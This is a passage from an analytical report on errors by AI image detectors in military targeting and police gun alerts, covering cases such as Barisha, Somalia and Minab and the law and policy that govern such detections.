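Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone developer quoted earlier, is more worried about missed targets than false ones. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets (a recall below 50%) because they are camouflaged. He expects automatic targeting to do better in large offensives, when equipment is out in the open.

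A developer could find more of the camouflaged vehicles by lowering the threshold, but that can also greatly increase the number of false detections, as the tests of open-vocabulary detectors showed. Matviyuk gave no figure for false detections, but he leaves the final strike to an operator "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow", so he evidently doesn't consider the software reliable enough to strike alone.

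Manson reports that automatic target recognition has also not been successful on the US attack drones she investigated. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms, which had searched satellite pictures for things like tanks, to recognise Chinese warships from a drone. The adapted algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but they arrived late, and engineers struggled to fit them to different drones.

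Officials told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea than on land. In a war over Taiwan, they might declare an area of sea hostile, give commercial ships time to leave, and then attack whatever the algorithms found there. The argument depends on the base rate of hostile vessels. If 90 of 100 vessels were hostile, a detector that could find ships but not identify them would still be right 90% of the time. In a busy shipping lane where 2 of 100 vessels were hostile, the same detector would be right 2% of the time.

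The argument depends on the area being empty of civilians. A fishing crew that missed the warning or had engine trouble would still be there. If the detector reported their boat, the detection would not be spurious, because the boat exists. The error would be in classifying the boat as hostile, which the officers would have done in advance when they declared everything in the area hostile.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had more success with Maven when it helped Ukraine from 2022. The corps passed on locations as "points of interest" to avoid the legal term "target". On some days it shared 70 of them, according to Kraus, and on its busiest day 267. These totals are limited evidence of success because they don't show how many of the points turned out to be real. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." His speed alone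 is no evidence that the detections were good, since participants in the experiments with random advice also often accepted what a machine told them. However, he may have been looking at obvious tanks, in which case a quick answer was reasonable.

### Barisha, 2019: a correct detection and a possible status error

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, published with The Intercept, describes a US helicopter attack on three farm labourers in Syria in 2019. The men were driving through the village of Barisha after a day at an olive press, on the night of the US raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was aimed at al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the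 men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

Shabibi presents the detected vehicle as the one carrying the three men. If that is right, Maven correctly reported a vehicle, so this was neither a spurious detection nor a misclassification. Whoever judged that the men were a threat made the decision that killed them. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, that judgment was a status error. The error is unconfirmed because the US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

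It is unclear from Shabibi's account whether the commander saw a neutral label, such as "vehicle", or one such as "hostile vehicle". With the second kind, the software or whoever designed its classes would already have decided who was inside, instead of leaving that question to people. Even a neutral label can influence a decision, because an officer may wonder why the system has picked out this vehicle.

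The case also shows how better detection can increase civilian harm. If observers notice four civilian vehicles near a series of raids, and commanders wrongly judge one in four to be hostile, they will attack one. If a detector raises the number noticed to eight and the commanders judge them no better, they will attack two, even though every detection was correct. The same detector might save soldiers by revealing a real attacker, as it did with the man in the bushes, so this isn't an argument against detecting vehicles. But if a force improves its detectors without getting better information about the people they find, it should expect some of the additional targets to be civilians.

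### Somalia before and after Maven

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside the military can count how many Maven's detections led to. Shabibi therefore compared all the strikes in Somalia that Airwars attributed to US forces in the two years before December 2017 and the two years after. The table gives the figures from the Intercept version, as Bot Mutiny reports them, and adds deaths per strike.

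| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, while strikes more than doubled. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

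The change in risk per strike is uncertain. If the shares of harmful strikes were exactly 1 in 7 and 1 in 5, a difference that large would arise by chance roughly 30% of the time even if the risk had not changed. The increase in the number of strikes is too big to attribute to chance, and it would fit one of Maven's aims, to find more targets.

However, the US government had changed the rules for strikes a few months earlier. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Before that, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes the 2017 changes as lowering the threshold for drone strikes, moving approval from the White House to lower levels of command, and reducing the required certainty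 about civilian casualties. Each of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, even if no image detector were used.

The timing also favours the rule change as an explanation. Amnesty International, whose counts SpaceWar reported, recorded 34 US strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years together. The surge began in April, which makes about 3.8 strikes a month, and nearly all of them came before Maven arrived. In 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia, Amnesty recorded 47 strikes, or 3.9 a month. The pace then rose to 12 a month in the first two months of 2019. Maven might have contributed to that later rise, but the detectors' arrival made no visible difference for a year. This is unsurprising, since the operators disconnected the software soon after they got it.

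The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the methods for finding and recording strikes may have changed partway through the second period. Airwars also relies heavily on local reports, and a strike in a remote area may leave few witnesses who can reach a journalist.

In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had harmed only two civilians, a woman and a child. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars' figure could be as much as 6,800% higher, or about 138. The Intercept (2019) describes a case in which the command cited unspecified "circumstantial factors" to explain how it classified the dead, and counted one person as a terrorist who apparently wasn't associated with al-Shabaab. If a military records the people it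 kills as enemies unless someone proves otherwise, it will count status errors as successful strikes, along with deaths that a faulty detector helped to cause.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and claims only that there is no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they support neither the conclusion that Maven increased the harm nor Palantir's reply that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians". A much better test would compare strikes that used Maven's detections with others in the same period, under the same rules. Researchers would still have to allow for the possibility that commanders used Maven in the more difficult cases.

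### Minab, 2026: an old entry in a database

The missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. More than 100 of them were under 12. The strike appears to have been a status error, because US records still classified the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval facility.

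The building's entry in the official target database was wrong for years. Amnesty's analysis of satellite pictures shows that a wall went up between the school and the compound some time between 2013 and 2016. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation reported by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. An automated replacement for the database is years behind schedule.

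Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, argue that image analysis might have prevented the strike. The compound was a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite pictures, which could have revealed the new wall and the separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone did. An internet search could also have found the school, which had its own website.

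This kind of software detects changes instead of objects, and it could check every target without waiting for a person to become suspicious. If it had flagged 200 of 1,000 targets and each had taken half an hour to review, 20 analysts could have finished the 100 hours of work in an afternoon. Many of the changes would have been harmless, such as a new car park, but a false alarm would only have taken up a reviewer's time.

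However, a person had already found in 2019 what the comparison would have shown. The failure was that this information didn't reach the database, and a software flag in another unconnected tool would have been just as useless. Albergotti's statement that AI would be unlikely to make this error therefore seems too optimistic. Software that compared current pictures and could delay a strike might well have prevented the error, but software that relied on the database would have repeated the old classification.

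Later reporting focuses more on the number of targets and how quickly they had to be approved. The New Indian Express summarises a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. According to that account, the collapse of diplomatic talks left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Some military personnel expected Maven to find inconsistent or outdated information in the intelligence. The Central Command team responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from the team reviewed the site.

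If this account is right, people may have relied on Maven for a check that it didn't perform. That would be an unusual form of automation bias, because they would have been trusting the absence of a warning. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. It has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. The addition suggests that the check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version had failed at its job.

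More time might not have been enough, since several unhurried reviews had already left the entry unchanged. Investigators reportedly found high confidence in the classification at every stage. But the reviewers all started from the same record, so their agreement added little evidence, just as a thousand video frames of the same shadow add little to the first. A reviewer who had a recent image and had not seen the old label would have provided a more independent check.

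The two explanations are compatible, because the database error made the school a target and the hurried checks failed to remove it. The Decoder reports that US doctrine also includes an optional process, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this process on the first day of a campaign, but it is still unclear whether anyone began the vetting.

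### Kabul, 2021: a mistake without Maven

Military strikes also kill civilians by mistake when no image detector is involved. In August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed 10 civilians. According to Kraus, Maven played no part in it.

One member of the Maven team drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the ten would have survived if resistance by Google employees to the company's work on Maven had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. That may be true, depending on what the people watching the video got wrong. A detector that drew a box around someone they had overlooked near the target might have made them stop. But if they had seen everyone and misjudged who they were, boxes labelled "person" and "vehicle" would not have helped, as at Barisha. A detector might also have made matters worse by labelling an ordinary object as a weapon.

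By the Pentagon's own figures, the machine was worse than human analysts at identifying objects, and much worse in bad weather. Another team member, however, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". He was thinking of a 2011 incident in which US forces attacked their own side, and he believed an algorithm would have recognised patterns that people had missed. Human mistakes are a good reason to look for better tools and the right standard for judging them, so people and machines should be tested on the same pictures, including pictures of civilians with farm tools, water containers and other harmless things.

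### What would show that a spurious detection had killed someone

None of these cases proves that a spurious detection by an image model caused a death. The vehicle at Barisha and the building at Minab both existed. Maven had no role in Kabul, and the Somalia comparison identifies no strike that followed a false detection.

This is less reassuring than it may seem. Maven's early detectors were wrong more than half the time, and the military has used its successors in several wars, so there have been many opportunities for mistakes. Reviewers may have caught all the dangerous ones, or some may have led to deaths that the military has attributed to other causes or never acknowledged. Outsiders have so little information about individual strikes that they would struggle to tell which is true.

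Some spurious detections would also be hard to recognise afterwards. A missile fired at a shadow in an empty field might hurt nobody, so nobody would report it. The deadlier mistake would be a false weapon in the hands of a real person, or a false launcher next to a real house. Investigators who found no weapon at the site might conclude that someone had carried it away. To tell these possibilities apart, they would need at least the following from each strike:

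- the original frames, with every box, class and score, the version of the model and the threshold
- a record of what each reviewer saw, how long they looked and whether they accepted the detection
- the other evidence against the target, and when each piece arrived
- pictures and witness accounts from the site afterwards

The frames would show whether the object was there, or at least whether a careful observer who hadn't seen the label could see it. The review record would show whether anyone had noticed the mistake and been overruled, as effectively happened at Kenwood. The other evidence matters because a false detection in the file may not have caused the strike. If an informant had already named the house and the commander had decided to attack before the model falsely detected a launcher, the strike would have gone ahead without the detection.

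A file on one strike can't provide an error rate. For that, the military would have to disclose how many detections its models produced, how many the reviewers rejected, and how many of the rest turned out to be correct. It could give totals by region and type of object without revealing where its drones had flown. Independent inspectors with security clearance could check a random sample of the files, including those on strikes that led to no complaint.

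The military already investigates some strikes in enough detail to make this practical. It investigated an attack near El Buur, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 that killed a woman and a child. Investigators acknowledged the deaths but found that US forces had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023), which supported the reporting. The inquiry was not public until The Intercept published it five years later. Maven had reached Somalia four months before the attack, so a complete file would have to state whether its detectors processed the drone video and what they detected.

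## What the law and test rules require of a detector that errs

The law of armed conflict, US weapons policy and US law on police stops all apply to decisions based on a false detection, but none of them sets a maximum error rate. Instead, they specify what a commander must check before an attack, what testers must do before a weapon enters service, and what an officer must know before stopping someone.

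### Doubt and verification in the law of armed conflict

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that mainly covers wars between states. Under its principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. Three articles deal with uncertain targets:

- Article 50: if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one.
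- Article 52: an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is in military use, attackers must presume that it isn't.
- Article 57: people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

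If a detector reports a rifle in a man's empty hands, Article 50 protects him while his status is in doubt. The Article 52 presumption matters more for errors about a building's status, such as the apparent one at the school in Minab. Article 57 applies to both kinds of error.

A false detection doesn't automatically put a commander in breach. Several states declared when they joined the treaty that they would judge commanders on the information reasonably available at the time. An investigator would therefore ask which checks were possible. A commander who had the picture and ten minutes to look at it, but acted on the label alone, could hardly claim to have done everything feasible. The claim would be much stronger if rockets were landing and the commander had no picture.

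States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. The United Kingdom declared that Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt, such as a 10% chance of error.

More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. The US accepts distinction and feasible precautions as binding but long disputed the presumption of civilian status. In 2023, the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

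### What a false-positive rate tells a commander

Suppose a detector with a tested recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% reports a rocket launcher beside a farmhouse. To use these figures, the commander needs an estimate of how common launchers are in the area.

| Among 5,000 vehicles | Inhabited farmland | Evacuated staging area |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 10 | 1,000 |
| Launchers detected | 9 | 900 |
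| Other vehicles reported as launchers | 50 | 40 |
| Share of detections that are real | 15% | 96% |

On the farmland, the figures are a strong reason not to attack on the detection alone. They could also help the commander decide which detections most need checking with a second drone, or show a legal adviser that the staff knew how often the system was wrong.

Whatever the figures, Article 57 requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it sets no probability above which checking can stop. Even in the staging area, if a drone could view the vehicle from another side within five minutes at little risk, the commander would still have to make that check. The rate may also come from tests on other terrain, and it doesn't show who is in the farmhouse, which the commander needs to know to apply the separate rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian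 harm.

### Testing weapons under Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version didn't ban them or require a "human in the loop" either.

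The directive requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and its definition of "failure" lists decoys among the possible causes. A weapon that attacks an inflatable tank can therefore count as having failed, even if its detector scored well on ordinary pictures. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data, and must test again after a change to make sure it has not weakened safety features. The military must also monitor whether a new environment calls for more tests, which in effect addresses distribution shift.

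Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially, so moving a tank-hunting drone from desert to snow could require another review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the requirement in urgent cases.

The directive contains no error limit. It directs officials to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. It also puts the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but doesn't specify the thresholds. A single limit for all weapons would make little sense, since a false detection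 by a missile-defence gun at sea endangers fewer civilians than one by a drone over a town. But without a published limit for any weapon, outsiders can't tell how demanding a detector's test was.

An unintended engagement is one against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". This definition fits a weapon that is sent to destroy launchers but fires at a shadow. It fits a status error less well, because a commander who deliberately attacks a building that an old record wrongly lists as military still hits the intended target.

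### Detectors that only advise

The directive covers some decision-support software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator or ranks them, as long as the operator selects what to attack. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. The same tank detector can therefore fall under different rules depending on the system it is part of.

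| Use of the detector | Does the directive apply? | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks any tank it detects | Yes | Yes |
| An armed drone marks possible tanks and the operator selects one | Yes | No |
| An unarmed surveillance drone marks possible tanks | No | No |
| A separate platform such as Maven recommends targets | Unclear | Probably not |

The directive protects least against spurious detections in the third row. An unarmed drone can start the chain that ends in a strike by another aircraft, yet the directive's test rules don't apply to the drone's detector. The duties of the commander who orders the strike still apply, and other Pentagon rules may too. For platforms like Maven, the directive's coverage depends largely on whether "weapon system" includes software that feeds information to a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions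 Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, and warns that a policy built around individual weapons may not suit a network of connected systems.

The first two rows can also be hard to tell apart. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class such as "tanks". Just Security describes a drone swarm sent after a formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the drones are then allowed to search for the individual tanks. If they do, their detectors determine which objects count as part of the formation, and the drones could target a farm vehicle that looks like a tank without any operator having seen it.

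Accreditation could fill part of this gap, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's scheme applies to image models whether or not they are attached to a weapon.

### Changes under way in 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

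The memorandum covers more than the directive. It requires testing of all AI that national security agencies adopt, including advisory software, and it applies to the Central Intelligence Agency, which Human Rights Watch (2023) noted was outside the directive despite its active role in the use of armed drones. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, that is a hard standard for image detectors, because their results fell so much on unfamiliar pictures. But the memorandum doesn't set the level they must maintain, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it. It also orders standard test methods for national security AI, and officials may classify those methods.

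US targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. An unpublished revision that the Pentagon approved in April describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revision also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, which the directive would allow the department to change.

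Congress may turn some of this policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the human-judgement rule and the review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to keep records of target selection data and logic, and a repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would give investigators some of the evidence they need to trace a death to a false detection. However, the Pentagon's request for the same year would cut by two-thirds the budget of the office responsible for realistic testing. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

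### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. That use would differ from Claude's reported role in Maven, where it summarises documents and ranks targets for people.

None of the benchmarks described earlier measures how often a model reports nonexistent objects in drone images, so they don't show whether Claude would be reliable enough. A relevant test would use the weapon's own camera and ordinary vehicles from the area where the weapon would be used.

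The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that US forces depend on. If a supplier concluded after a sale that its model made too many errors for a particular weapon, it could warn the Pentagon, but under this policy it should have no way to switch the model off.

### Police stops based on a machine's alert

American police may briefly stop a person if they have "reasonable suspicion" of a crime, a standard from the Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). The officer must be able to point to specific facts, not just a hunch. To pat someone down, the officer must also reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. An arrest requires probable cause, which is a higher standard, and a court may treat a stop as an arrest if officers use handcuffs or draw their guns.

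The Supreme Court has not decided whether a gun detector's alert is enough for a stop, but its cases on anonymous tips are one possible guide. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Police searched him and found one. The court held the search unlawful because the caller had accurately described the man's appearance but had given police no reason to believe the claim about the gun. It refused to make an exception for firearms, although it left open whether police might need less justification for a search in places such as schools. An alert with a photograph has a similar weakness, because the picture may leave no doubt about whom the detector flagged without making it any more likely that the person has a gun.

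In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted an anonymous emergency call about a dangerous driver as grounds for a traffic stop, partly because the caller had evidently seen the driving and police could trace such calls. A detector's log is at least as traceable as a phone call, but a detector, unlike a caller, does not risk punishment for a false report.

Drug-sniffing dogs may be a closer comparison, because police can test them. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a dog's success in controlled tests can be enough to make its alert trustworthy, unless the defendant produces evidence against it. The court gave less weight to records from the street, because they omit drugs the dog missed and because an apparent false alert may be a correct response to the smell of drugs that are no longer there. Logs of gun alerts have similar problems,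 since they omit missed guns and some of the "false" alerts show replicas.

A court that followed *Harris* might give a vendor's test results a lot of weight, which would be a mistake if it ignored the base rate. If one person in 1,000 carries a gun, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would be right in only about 8% of its alerts. The Supreme Court has avoided attaching percentages to these standards, so 8% might or might not be enough. The defence could ask what share of past alerts at the same school turned out to be guns, which bears much more directly on the officer's decision than the vendor's results.

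Unlike a dog or an anonymous caller, a detector also gives police a picture they can examine before they act. If they don't, a judge could reasonably ask why. Officers may normally rely on a dispatcher's report if the person it came from had good grounds, but after a cancelled alert, as at Kenwood, it is harder to say whose knowledge counts. Even a correct gun detection may not justify a stop in the many states that allow adults to carry guns in public.

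Some agencies set stricter rules for themselves. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches and seizures. A revision described in MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* keeps that ban but allows the department's chief AI officer to waive it where other law and government-wide policy permit. The rule doesn't bind local police. It also doesn't specify what counts as a second basis, so the second basis could be a reviewer who glances at the alert picture and agrees, which may add very little.

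### Accuracy duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate but sets no minimum accuracy. Makers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use and design the systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as those in policing.

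The EU AI Act's list of high-risk police uses includes assessing the reliability of evidence and predicting whether someone will offend. Camera software that flags guns without identifying anyone isn't clearly on the list, so the act's accuracy duties may not apply to the kind of system Kenwood used. The act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A country could therefore require accuracy figures for a police system while EU law required none for a similar detector on an armed drone.

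### How good is good enough

Some defenders of military AI compare it with people, including the Maven team member who thought a machine couldn't be worse than a human. The White House memorandum likewise says that AI can help to minimise harm to civilians. The comparison is appealing because rejecting a detector that makes fewer mistakes than analysts could lead to more deaths. But a detector that makes half as many errors per picture as an analyst will still make ten times as many in total if it searches twenty times as many pictures.

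An absolute limit would avoid that problem if it capped the expected number of false targets that reach a commander. The Pentagon's work on minimum thresholds is a step towards limits of some kind, but officials have resisted fixed standards for human control. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described "appropriate levels of human judgment" in 2016 as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the situation. The same argument applies to error rates, as the farmland example shows, but it is a better argument for setting a different limit for each mission than for publishing no limit.

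Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines these weapons much as the Pentagon does. In 2021, it recommended banning those that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow others only where no civilians are present, with human supervision and strict limits on targets, area and duration. These restrictions would reduce the harm from false detections even if the detector didn't improve, because a weapon that fires at a shadow in an empty area hits only the ground. The proposed ban on targeting people rests partly on an ethical objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, and better test results would not remove that objection.

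Developers are often more cautious than their technology requires. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage, Just Security reports. The main argument against requiring an operator's decision, made in the US doctrine revision, is that the speed of future wars and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". That argument is stronger for a ship's crew, who may have seconds to stop a missile, than for someone planning a strike on a building, who usually has longer. The experiments on reviewers also show that requiring human approval can fail to stop a machine's mistakes.

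Human involvement doesn't guarantee a lawful target either. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three civilians. Operators had directed it to the station, and its software then apparently picked out the propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). If that is right, the detector found a real object, and the unlawful choice was the human decision to send the drone there, unless the station had some military use.

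Outlook India reports that states agreed in September 2026 on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. They scheduled a conference in Geneva for 16 to 20 November to consider next steps, including whether existing law is enough or new restrictions are needed.
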